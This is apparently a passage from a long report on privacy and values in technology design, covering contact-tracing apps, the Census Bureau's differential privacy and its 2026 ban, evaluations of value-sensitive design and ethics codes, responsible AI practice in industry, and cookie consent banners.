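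| Nobody uses the contact data for other purposes | A promise, and later a law with exceptions | Mostly technical, since there is no central list to use |

DP-3T still required some trust. A server operator could record the internet addresses of phones that uploaded keys, and users had to rely on Apple's and Google's software. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones were writing some of the contact data to a system log that other pre-installed apps could read. The fault was in the software, not the protocol, and Google had to fix it.

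Germany allows a fairer comparison than Singapore and Britain do because two apps operated there under the same police and courts. The official Corona-Warn-App used the Apple and Google interface. Luca, a private app, let customers check in at restaurants and stored their contact details centrally in encrypted form, which a venue and a health office could decrypt together. After a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, the police obtained the details of 21 guests this way, although the law prohibited it. The prosecutors later apologised. Nobody held such a list for the Corona-Warn-App, so the police could not have obtained one from it even if the law had allowed it.

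### Why the Census Bureau added noise

The US Census Bureau could not avoid collecting sensitive data, since a census consists of people's answers. The law forbids it to publish anything that would identify an individual's answers, but legislators, researchers and businesses want figures for areas as small as a city block. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, describe how the bureau's methods changed. In 1970 it withheld tables that covered fewer than five households. By 1990 users were complaining about the gaps, and the bureau had realised that withholding tables did not protect people well enough. It began swapping the records of similar households in nearby areas, which adds error to the tables.

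Publishing only totals doesn't solve the problem, because someone can combine them to work out the figure for a single firm. In *An American privacy emergency*, the computer scientist Dwork (2026) imagines a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the bureau publishes no figures for single firms but reports that the two breweries have 32 employees in total, South Bend's two firms have 28, and the county's two publicly owned firms, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company, have 20. Adding 32 and 20 counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting 28 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees.

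The 2010 census produced about 150 billion statistics, many of them for census blocks with an average of 29 people. Census Bureau researchers treated a small part of these statistics as equations and solved them by computer to reconstruct individual records. Abowd and Hawes report that 91.8% of the reconstructed records matched the confidential ones on block, sex, race, ethnicity and age, with most adult ages grouped into ranges of a few years. According to *Equitable differential privacy*, the figure was 46% when age had to match exactly and 71% when it could be off by one year.

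These records had no names, so an attacker would still have to match them with another source, such as a marketing database. The bureau estimated that it could correctly identify at least 17% of the population this way. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance could explain many of the matches between reconstructed and real records, because guessing is easy on a block where most people are alike. This is a good objection to the headline figures, but it is less reassuring for people who differ from their neighbours. Guessing would miss them, and they may have the most to fear from exposure.

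### A count with noise

For 2020 the bureau adopted differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what it publishes. Suppose x and x′ are two sets of census records that differ in only one person's record, and M is the program that turns records into published figures by adding random noise. As Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) explain in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

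P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in S) + δ

The number e is about 2.718, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance, set to zero in the strictest version. The important number is ε (epsilon), the privacy loss. If ε and δ are both zero, the results are equally likely whether or not the bureau used Maria's real answers, so they reveal nothing about her but are also useless. As ε rises, the figures can become more accurate, but her protection weakens.

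The guarantee covers only what Maria's own record adds. If the census shows that nearly everyone in her village is over 60, a stranger can guess that she is too, but could have done so even if she had never filled in the form.

The simplest way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which makes large errors rarer than small ones. Adding or removing one person changes a count by 1, so the noise must have an average size of 1/ε. It is smaller than about 3/ε in 95% of cases.

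| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 person | 10 people |
| 95% range for a place of 40 people | 37 to 43, or ±7.5% | 10 to 70, or ±75% |
| 95% range for a place of 40,000 people | 39,997 to 40,003, or ±0.0075% | 39,970 to 40,030, or ±0.075% |

Suppose an attacker knows that 39 other people live in the village and thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria does too. After seeing the published count, the attacker can be at most 73% sure that she lives there if ε is 1, and 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1. People in the city get the same protection, with almost no loss of accuracy in the city's count.

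The village's figures lose much more accuracy. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* discusses what this means for health research. If two of the 40 villagers have a disease, the true rate is 5%. With ε at 0.1, a researcher who divides by the published population could easily get 3% or 20%.

Privacy losses also add up. If the bureau publishes ten counts that include Maria, each with an ε of 0.1, her total ε is 1. The bureau must therefore divide a total ε, which it calls the privacy-loss budget, among all the tables it wants to publish.

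### The budget and small communities

The bureau's program, TopDown, uses a different kind of noise from this example, with fewer very large errors. It adds noise to counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas down to blocks, and then adjusts the results so that they add up and contain no fractions or negative numbers. These adjustments introduce a bias, because an empty block's count cannot fall below zero and any error therefore makes the block look inhabited. In tests on 2010 data, Abowd and colleagues found that the program slightly overestimated the smallest blocks on average and underestimated larger ones.

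State populations get no noise because they determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. The program also reports the exact number of homes on each block, since local governments use these figures to check the bureau's address list.

A committee of senior officials set the privacy-loss budget, ε. In its early test data, ε was 4.0 for the records of people. After data users objected to the errors, the committee raised this to 10.3 for the next test, as the Census Bureau announced in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). In June 2021 the committee chose 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, a total of 19.61, according to the Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*.

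An ε of 17.14 is far from the values in the worked example. It allows an attacker's odds on a fact about Maria to change by a factor of about 28 million, which is almost no limit. Her actual protection is stronger, because no single table uses the whole budget. The committee also gave blocks only about 4% of the budget for people, down from about half in the April test, so her exact location became harder to find even as the total rose. Abowd and colleagues warn against judging the system by a single value of ε. Their warning is reasonable, but the formal guarantee was the main argument for differential privacy, and few census respondents could work out how much of it remains.

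The extra budget made most figures quite accurate. In the tests on 2010 data, the average error in a county's population was under two people, even for counties with fewer than 1,000 residents. For blocks it was about five people, which is a large error for a block of 29. This is manageable if data users combine blocks into larger areas, because many of the errors cancel out.

States combine census blocks into electoral districts, which the law requires to have nearly equal populations. They also use census data to check whether a map dilutes the votes of racial minorities. Alabama sued unsuccessfully in 2021 to stop the use of differential privacy. Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested the April data, made before the last increase in the privacy budget. They found that the noise made it impossible to equalise districts as precisely as courts expect, and that it tended to undercount racially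 mixed areas. By contrast, *Census TopDown* (2022), an independent study of reconstructed data for Texas, found that mapmakers could still balance districts reasonably well and detect racially polarised voting.

The bureau set its own target for redistricting, which was that in at least 95% of areas, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population should change by no more than five percentage points. The final settings met the target for towns and similar places with as few as 200 to 249 people, and for all 73 test cases from the Department of Justice. Residents of a village of 100 people would have chosen a different target.

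For larger groups, ordinary counting errors are more serious than the noise. The bureau estimated from a follow-up survey that the 2020 census missed about 5% of Hispanic people and 5.6% of Native Americans living on reservations, after allowing for people it counted twice.

The treatment of Native American areas also shows what designers can do once they know who is losing out. TopDown works down through states and counties, but the Navajo Nation includes parts of many counties in three states, so its figures would have combined the noise from all those parts. The engineers gave tribal areas their own branch of the hierarchy so that the program could measure them more directly. This made the tribal figures more accurate without a larger privacy-loss budget, but it made the figures for some counties and smaller areas slightly less accurate.

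### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce banned noise from all new statistical products of the Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes accurate information the primary objective. The bureau must now protect people by "coarsening", such as rounding figures or grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban covers household swapping as well as differential privacy, ruling out methods the bureau has used since 1990.

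The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls this a positive change but accepts that it can mean less detail, especially for small areas and small groups. The 2020 figures will stay as they are, and the bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Small communities had the best reason to complain about noise, and they may now get a less detailed figure or none. A village of 40 might appear only as "fewer than 50", which is accurate but doesn't help a researcher who needs to know whether the village is growing.

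APDU, an association of data users that opposes the order, predicts in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that it will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both. APDU also reports an indefinite delay affecting the American Community Survey. Dwork, who helped to invent differential privacy and so has a stake in the matter, attributes the order to politics. She and her co-signatories point to a think tank founded by the White House budget director, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship from the census, although publishing that information would be illegal. The complaint does not prove the department's motive, but it is a reason to watch how the bureau protects small groups in 2030.

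The technical case against the order is stronger. The brewery example shows that grouped figures can reveal individual ones. Withholding figures can fail too, because an attacker who learns one missing number from another source may be able to calculate others. Noise does make published counts less accurate, as the order's supporters say, but so did swapping, and the bureau had to keep the details of swapping secret. With differential privacy it could publish the code and the settings, which let outsiders measure the loss of accuracy and argue about it.

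The courts have not settled the argument. A group of Florida Republicans challenged the 2020 census methods in 2025, but judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because it came too late, and dismissed a new complaint in July for lack of standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* presents questions about standing, timing and how the bureau fills in missing people, so a ruling may barely address noise.

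### What design could settle

The designers of DP-3T showed that a phone can warn its owner about contact with an infected stranger without giving anyone a list of contacts. Ministers who claimed to need the list for that purpose would now have to explain why. The designers could not settle how many days a warned person should stay at home or who should pay for it. A government that wanted the contact data for research could still argue for it openly.

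Mathematicians showed that the census bureau can publish a nearly exact count for a city of 40,000 while hiding whether any particular person lives there, but no method can do both for a village of 40. Someone has to choose between the villagers' privacy and the usefulness of their figures, and ε only makes that choice explicit. The bureau's committee made one choice in 2021, and a cabinet secretary imposed a different one in 2026.

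The secretary could do so because the bureau keeps everyone's answers and decides how to protect them each time it publishes. A British minister could not sign an order to get the contacts of everyone who used the NHS app in 2020, because the phones deleted them long ago and the government never had a copy.

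## Whether methods and codes change what designers do

Cryptographers designed DP-3T, and the Census Bureau employs statisticians to keep people's answers confidential, but most software comes from ordinary teams with deadlines and no ethics specialist. Advocates of value-sensitive design (VSD) want these teams to adopt a method, and professional associations want them to follow a code of ethics. Researchers have often found that such efforts lead designers to know more and talk more about values, but have seldom shown that they change what designers build.

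### What researchers have done with the method

If VSD changes technology, its literature should describe many technologies developed with it. For *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) searched academic libraries for VSD publications from 1996 to 2016. They found 229 and could read 219 of them.

| What the publication does | Number |
|---|---|
| Uses none of the three investigations | 106 |
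| Only analyses values | 63 |
| Contributes a technique | 22 |
| Proposes an extension of VSD | 11 |
| Develops technology with conceptual, empirical and technical investigations | 17 |

Designers who follow VSD are meant to go back and forth among the investigations, but only four of the 17 full projects reported doing so. These were the Mozilla cookie project, the code-sharing system that led to value dams and flows, a travel aid for blind and deaf-blind passengers, and a study of why people contribute to Wikipedia. Only three of the 17 described a specific way of finding stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but the only structured method any of them offered for handling such conflicts was value dams and flows.

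In 11 projects, the researchers searched existing technology for features that suited their values, such as encryption for security, and relied mostly on their own background knowledge. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to the method, as with UrbanSim's fine grid.

Winkler and Spiekermann counted what researchers reported, and a short conference paper may leave out a second round of interviews. They also could not see projects that companies did not publish. But their criticism has held up fairly well. Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen reviewed how studies from 1996 to 2023 handled the technical investigation and thought this part of the method still needed refining. For AI, CAIS's *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026) summarises a review by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer, who found that many studies cite VSD without consistently combining all three investigations. They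 also note that "an AI system" can mean anything from one model to a whole public service, which makes it hard to identify the stakeholders.

Health care should be a favourable field for value-sensitive design (VSD), since it has strong professional ethics. Long, Novak and Walsh (2024), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, looked for elements of VSD in recent studies, whether or not the researchers used the name. Of the 819 articles their search produced, only nine qualified. Six of those mainly identified values, and two went as far as a prototype.

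One of the nine does show interviews affecting a design. Its researchers interviewed 17 patients, clinicians and designers about software that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can talk to them about the care they want. The interviewees disagreed about who should see the prediction. The team then looked at other ways to fit the software into hospital routines, and made clear that the prediction would be used only to identify patients who needed such a conversation. That restricts how the software is used, though the team still had to keep to it.

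### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

A code of ethics takes fewer resources than a method and can reach far more people. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, has had one since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves this purpose, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

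Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 78 of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with the option to open the full text. The other 90 learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 short dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer. Most of the dilemmas were based on questions programmers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

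The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the background page did not change the result.

The control group also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a code with a general reminder rather than with nothing. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement. In one, a developer could either copy data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office, and 87% of the people with the code and 88% of those without it chose to stay late.

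The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the dilemma about user data, 56% of participants with the code preferred one action, compared with 42% of those without it. Chance could easily produce one gap of that size among 11 dilemmas, but so could a real effect. Finally, participants only said what they would do, and they had no manager or deadline. A code that made no difference to their answers seems unlikely to change what they do at work.

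An incidental finding is more encouraging. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Among the 105 professionals, only one mentioned Volkswagen, and 42 had agreed to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might work better than giving them a code of ethics. However, the comparison was not randomized, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

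Specific instructions can have a much larger effect. In 2018 Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues reported an experiment in which 40 computer science students programmed the part of a website that stores passwords. Only 2 of the 20 students whose instructions did not mention security attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who were asked for secure storage. The researchers examined the code students wrote, which is more direct evidence than answers to dilemmas. The result also supports the idea behind the value hierarchy, which should end in requirements this definite.

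### A course for Dutch government IT staff

Designers would then need to learn how to write such requirements and do so at work. The Delft course on Design for Values covered the learning. Sattlegger and colleagues taught it twice at a Dutch government IT organisation between March 2022 and March 2024, in six four-hour sessions over three months. Participants practised on two imaginary AI systems, one for scheduling electric car charging and one for telling people which benefits they may claim. They listed stakeholders, wrote scenarios about future use, built value hierarchies and tried the four strategies for value conflicts.

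One group met again several months after its course, and the other after a year. Participants responded to 13 statements by holding up a green card to agree, a red card to disagree, or both. The table shows nine people's answers to eight of the statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Both | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know more about the ethics of data applications | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| I can raise ethical matters with colleagues and say what I need from them | 7 | 2 | 0 |
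| I can do the same with clients | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| I use parts of the course when I take on or carry out assignments | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| The course gave me practical tools for my daily tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| I ask critical questions about values more often | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| I consult my team or client about values more often | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| I need more support from my organisation to apply what I learned | 0 | 2 | 7 |

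The clearest benefit was a shared language. People who had only had a gut feeling that something was wrong could now name the values in conflict and explain the problem to a client. The language worked best with colleagues who had also taken the course.

Participants remembered the value hierarchy as one of the most helpful parts. They used it to think about values at the start of a project, especially in the first conversations with a client, but not to derive technical requirements. This may be partly because the group included advisers, project managers, architects, an interaction designer and a director, but nobody with the title of programmer. Some said that ethical design decisions were not part of their daily work.

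For these people, talking about values early may have been the better use of the course anyway. One participant had worked on a real system for telling people about subsidies they could claim. The team had considered privacy, transparency and fairness, but had assumed that people didn't claim because they didn't know about the money. The participant later realized that some might not claim because they distrusted the government. If so, even a fair and private app would not get them to claim, and no technical requirement would have revealed the mistake.

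The participants also described obstacles. When a law already covered a subject, clients saw less need to discuss values. Political priorities could change suddenly. One participant said that government projects usually settled value conflicts by accepting whatever was good enough, often because money and time had run out. Two others did not know how to tell whether they had translated a value into a good norm. Several wanted the managers and clients who make the decisions to take the course too.

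Some course participants changed their organisation instead of a product. They put parts of the method into contract documents, worked on a statement of the organisation's values, and set up a working group on AI. The contract documents could matter more than any single design, because they also apply to projects whose staff never took the course. Sattlegger and colleagues did not track what happened to these documents.

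The evaluation has several weaknesses. Most participants had volunteered, and many said they already cared about ethics, which left less room for the course to change them. They gave their answers to the people who had taught them. Their answers are also hard to reconcile, since seven of nine said they did not need more support from their organisation, but in discussion they asked for more guidance from it. Without a comparison group, Sattlegger and colleagues could not separate the effect of the course from that of growing concern in the Dutch government after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. But van de Poel, one of the evaluators, helped to develop Design for Values and so had a stake in it, which makes the finding that nobody used the method for one of its main purposes easier to believe than the evaluators'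 praise.

Students who controlled their own projects did change their designs. Berney, Hardebolle and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics-by-Design Canvas*, describe a large worksheet with sections for welfare, fairness, autonomy, privacy and sustainability. In each section, a team writes down risks and ways to reduce them. Management students in groups of about three used it for two hours while designing prototypes. One group dropped a plan to connect users with each other because it threatened their privacy. Another added a desktop version to make its app fairer. A third kept ready-made chatbot replies it had meant to remove, after realising that they reduced several risks.

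Berney and colleagues also asked 26 students to map the ethical risks of information systems before and after the ten-week project. The maps' average score rose from about 2.5 to 4.4 out of 8. The students had also attended a four-hour lecture on ethics, and the study had no comparison group, so the worksheet may explain only part of the increase.

The students could drop a feature the same afternoon because they had no client or sales target. The Dutch professionals knew at least as much about ethics but needed other people's agreement to drop one. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that training makes more difference when designers have the authority to act on it.

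### Privacy officers and engineers

Companies have tried to provide that authority by appointing senior staff to look after privacy. The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine American chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. They published the results in 2011 and extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and Britain for their 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*.

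The American officers talked more about customers' trust and expectations, and about anticipating what the Federal Trade Commission might consider unfair, than about obeying rules on notice and consent. The best-placed officers could reach top executives and had staff in the units that developed products. Bamberger and Mulligan found similar arrangements in Germany, while privacy staff in France and Spain concentrated more on formal compliance. The two researchers concluded that a somewhat vague law, an active regulator and a strong profession could make companies take privacy seriously.

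For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other people who build products, as well as lawyers. Waldman, who has argued that companies satisfy privacy law with paperwork, reports that privacy hardly entered into much of the design work. Many engineers thought it meant only giving users a notice or encrypting their data. They often had little contact with their company's privacy staff and made design decisions without them.

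These accounts are less contradictory than they seem. A chief privacy officer knows what policies the company has adopted and which executives support them, while an engineer knows what happens when a new feature needs a database. A company could have an influential officer and a sincere policy, and its engineers might still store every user's location because nobody asked them not to. "Meet customers' expectations" is also hard to program, so engineers may be asked only for encryption, which is much easier to specify and test.

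The choice of interviewees probably widened the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders, so they learned what a strong privacy office can look like rather than what is typical. People also tend to see their own work as important, so privacy officers are likely to believe that their policies reach the product. Engineers may not notice a privacy office's influence when it reaches them as an ordinary requirement, such as deleting records after 30 days.

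Waldman's interviews are more direct evidence of what designers do, but neither study compared products. Researchers could test the question better by following one decision through a company, from the officer's policy to the specification and the finished code, to see where the policy stopped influencing the work.

### Practices that start a discussion

Some everyday practices seem to lead design teams to discuss values without a formal method. Katie Shilton, an information scientist, did fieldwork at a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, where engineers and students were writing phone apps that recorded people's movements and habits. She called practices "values levers" when they opened discussion of values and helped a team agree on them as design criteria.

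In one such practice, team members tested a prototype on themselves. They carried the phones and saw how much the data revealed about their own lives, which made privacy a practical problem. Applying to the university's ethics board had a similar effect, because the team had to explain in writing what it would collect and why. Working with people from other disciplines did too, as did having a colleague, Shilton, whose role included asking about values. Her role was much like that of the "values advocate" Manders-Huits proposed.

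This is useful because companies already do some of these things for other reasons. Programmers routinely test their own products, so a manager could ask them to look at what the product has recorded about them. But Shilton helped create the discussions that the research described, so it is hard to know what the team would have done alone. The laboratory also had no need to sell advertising, whereas a commercial team might hold the same discussion and then keep collecting the data.

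Outside a university, the owner of a platform can start the discussion. Daniel Greene and Shilton later read forums where programmers discussed iPhone and Android apps. iPhone developers often talked about privacy because Apple could reject their apps and they were trying to work out what it would approve. Their idea of privacy followed Apple's rules. Android developers more often saw privacy as a set of features to defend users against companies that collect data, including Google. Employers had not sent either group on a course.

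### What 161 studies of industry found

The broadest evidence concerns "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on issues such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who develop AI in companies.

Studies have found changes in how developers work. In early studies, many developers had never heard of the free software toolkits for measuring fairness, and some saw no ethical issues in their work. If anyone tested for bias, it was usually one keen employee or a team responding to bad publicity. Since 2023, more studies have described regular fairness tests, specialist jobs and standard documents. Some companies include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which gives people a reason to write it when they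 are busy.

Much of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing different people at different companies, and developers may simply have learned what researchers like to hear. One study avoided the first problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They thought the people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the studies reported that people lacked the necessary expertise, and more than 120 reported that companies gave the work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. More than 100 found the available guidance too abstract. Tools can also give false confidence. Some developers tried to prevent bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. Others ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue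 that a model was fair.

Law seems to have had more influence than methods. European developers often said they learned about these issues through the GDPR, and privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. Employees used the risk of breaking a law to persuade managers to pay for ethical work, sometimes before the law had taken effect. This supports the case for rights and regulation, at least as a way to get attention and money for ethical work.

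But Deng and colleagues share Waldman's worry about paperwork, which they call "symbolic compliance". They cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who described how American employers responded to discrimination law by creating personnel procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of employees had not improved. Hiring the new AI specialists could likewise make a company appear to act in good faith without improving its products, so the number of ethics jobs is weak evidence of better products.

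Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined these methods. Only three observed people at work in their usual setting, and only two ran controlled experiments. Few studied generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which sells AI and helped to create one of the fairness toolkits, but they still criticize the industry. They want researchers to stop listing familiar obstacles, test remedies in real companies and follow teams for longer.

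### Where concerns get lost

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question researchers' usual description of the problem as a gap between principles and practice. They think it misleadingly suggests that people begin with clear principles and then fail to apply them. They interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Commercial greed explains less in this field because nearly everyone wants to stop exploitation, but the interviewees still disagreed about what that required.

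One interviewee's organisation, which runs a chatbot for people who may be victims, treats traceability as a danger because an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. An investigator who searches the dark web for victims wanted to combine as much data as possible, because tracing victims is how they are found. The interviewee and the investigator would probably both endorse "respect privacy" in a questionnaire, but a course on why privacy matters would not settle what either should build.

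Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish four points at which a concern can disappear, and propose a different remedy for each.

| Point | How the concern disappears | Example from the interviews | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it | Asked about racial profiling, an investigator had little to say | Bring in other kinds of knowledge, including that of affected people |
| Judgement | Something else outweighs it | A company put revenue ahead of harm to workers | Record who made the trade-off and why |
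| Action | People lack the means to act, or leave the matter to someone else | A researcher had no money or contacts to work with the intended users | Provide resources, authority and clear responsibilities |
| Building it in | It shapes a design that nobody uses or maintains | Organisations dropped tools after staff left | Pay for upkeep and check what the final system kept |

Some concerns did change the design. The chatbot has no user accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff supported adding photographs to tell apart workers with similar names, but the team left the photographs out because it decided the risk to workers was too great. An audit of the finished tool could easily miss this decision, because auditors tend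 to examine only the data a system holds.

The scheme helps to explain why the Delft course had limited effects. A shared language can help people notice a concern and argue for it, but it doesn't give them money, authority or a client who agrees. Do-Ngoc and Carmel go a little too far in dismissing the gap between principles and practice, though. A company that promises to delete customers' records and then keeps them has such a gap. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also relied on what 14 people said about their own work, and did not observe the systems in use or interview any survivors.

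### What a decisive trial would look like

A convincing trial would examine what teams build. Suppose a large software company has 200 teams about to start work on features that use personal data. Researchers randomly assign half of them to a VSD process with a trained guide. The other teams spend the same number of hours with a consultant on general product quality, because extra time to think might improve any team's work. All the teams work under the same laws and have similar budgets.

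Before the trial, the researchers publish the outcomes they will measure. These could include how many kinds of personal data each feature stores, how long it keeps them, and whether the most protective setting is the default. Assessors who don't know which process a team followed examine the software at release and again a year later. The researchers also read the meeting notes and specifications. If VSD teams discuss more concerns than the other teams but write the same specifications, the method has not turned those concerns into requirements. If their specifications differ but the released features do not, somebody probably overruled the teams.

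The trial could also test the sceptics' argument about power. In half of each group, a feature would not go on sale until a named executive had answered the team's concerns in writing. If VSD made little difference without this rule and a large difference with it, that would suggest that designers know what to do but need someone to make managers listen. If the rule worked equally well without VSD, companies could save the cost of the method.

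Such a trial needs more teams than researchers usually get. Suppose 30% of features would normally have the protective default. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 93 teams in each group. Detecting a rise to 70% would take about 24 in each group. The researchers might also have to assign whole departments instead of single teams, to stop colleagues from passing on what they had learned, and would then need even more teams.

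A cheaper version would hire freelance programmers to build the same small app, much as Naiakshina's students all programmed the same task. It could show whether a method changes what designers do when nobody obstructs them, but not whether an employer would accept the result. Researchers would need a company's cooperation to test that. Software companies already routinely run randomised experiments on their users, for instance to compare two versions of a button. They would have to let outsiders run one on their own teams and agree in advance to publish the result even if the method made no difference.

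## Whether the aims survive in systems people use

Designers can build what they intended and still get a result nobody wanted. Cookie banners, Apple's tracking prompt and Dutch software for finding benefit fraud all operated for years, so outsiders can compare the values the designers intended with the values built into the finished systems, and with how the systems affected people.

### From cookie law to cookie banners

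In 2009 the EU amended its ePrivacy Directive to require consent before a website stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for, such as a shopping basket. Advertising trackers therefore need consent. The rule had little effect at first. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a four-year study in which 49% of websites set cookies before getting consent, and the share breaking the rules did not fall.

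The GDPR raised the standard for consent in May 2018. People must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, and by a clear action, so a box ticked in advance does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Many websites responded by installing a consent platform, a ready-made pop-up from a company such as OneTrust or Quantcast that records each visitor's answer and passes it to advertisers.

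In September 2019 Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common platforms for consent banners. They set three minimum conditions for a lawful banner: visitors must actively consent, rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box may start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button to reject everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. Sites that listed their partner companies named a median of 315. The researchers did not check button colours or wording, so the true share of lawful banners was probably even lower.

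The platforms' designers had some influence over whether banners met the conditions. About 26% of Quantcast's banners did, compared with fewer than 2% of OneTrust's. Some platforms still let website owners choose implied consent for European visitors, although the law did not recognise it. Removing that option would have corrected this on many websites at once.

Banners have improved since then. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, visited 2,061 websites from Britain in May 2026 and found notices on 1,058 of them. About 67% of the notices had a direct reject button, whereas only 12.6% of the sites in the 2019 study made rejecting as quick as accepting. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large change. Fines may have helped. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine against Google for hiding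 the option to refuse behind an extra click.

Even so, half of the notices in 2026 failed British requirements. A third had no direct way to refuse, and another 17% had one but made the accept button more prominent. Other audits suggest that websites have moved from omitting the reject button to subtler pressure. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of Germany's 500 most popular websites, in which 86% of banners with a reject option used visual nudges towards acceptance. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) examined 2,579 websites and found that European sites complied more often than others but were also more likely to manipulate visitors through colour and layout.

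Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, examined what websites do as well as what they display. Among 838 European sites with a consent dialog, 44% set cookies before the visitor answered and 23% did so after a refusal, although some of those cookies may have been necessary. Their figures on button design are less reliable. They report that no site highlighted its accept button, but elsewhere link two consent platforms to that practice, and Clarke and Mehrnezhad found it in 35% of notices that offered a choice.

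Blind people face a further obstacle. Screen-reading software could read 95% of the notices in Clarke and Mehrnezhad's study, but it announced only 39% as soon as the page loaded. Someone who hears a page from top to bottom may not reach the notice until the end, if at all, so a banner that lets sighted visitors give informed consent may not do the same for blind visitors.

### What a missing button does

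To measure how much design affects people's answers, Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Removing "reject all" from the pop-up's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing individual purposes or companies on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the website or sat along its edge made no difference to consent, though people ignored pop-ups along the edge far more often.

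Hardly anyone used the detailed controls. In 93% of cases people never went beyond the first page, and only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies. The law requires specific consent, but people rarely give it even when the design lets them.

Forty people, most of them students, are too few for a precise estimate. An experiment by Christine Utz and her colleagues, with more than 80,000 users, supports the general result. Acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were ticked by default. Neither number is good evidence of how many people wanted tracking. Most users were probably trying to get rid of the notice, as the Mozilla cookie team had feared when it added minimal distraction to its criteria.

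The difference matters because an answer changes what a website does. Clarke and Mehrnezhad counted requests to known trackers during a first visit:

| | Average requests per site | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visitor answers | 43.4 | 16 |
| After accepting | 218.5 | 51 |
| After rejecting | 44.5 | 18 |

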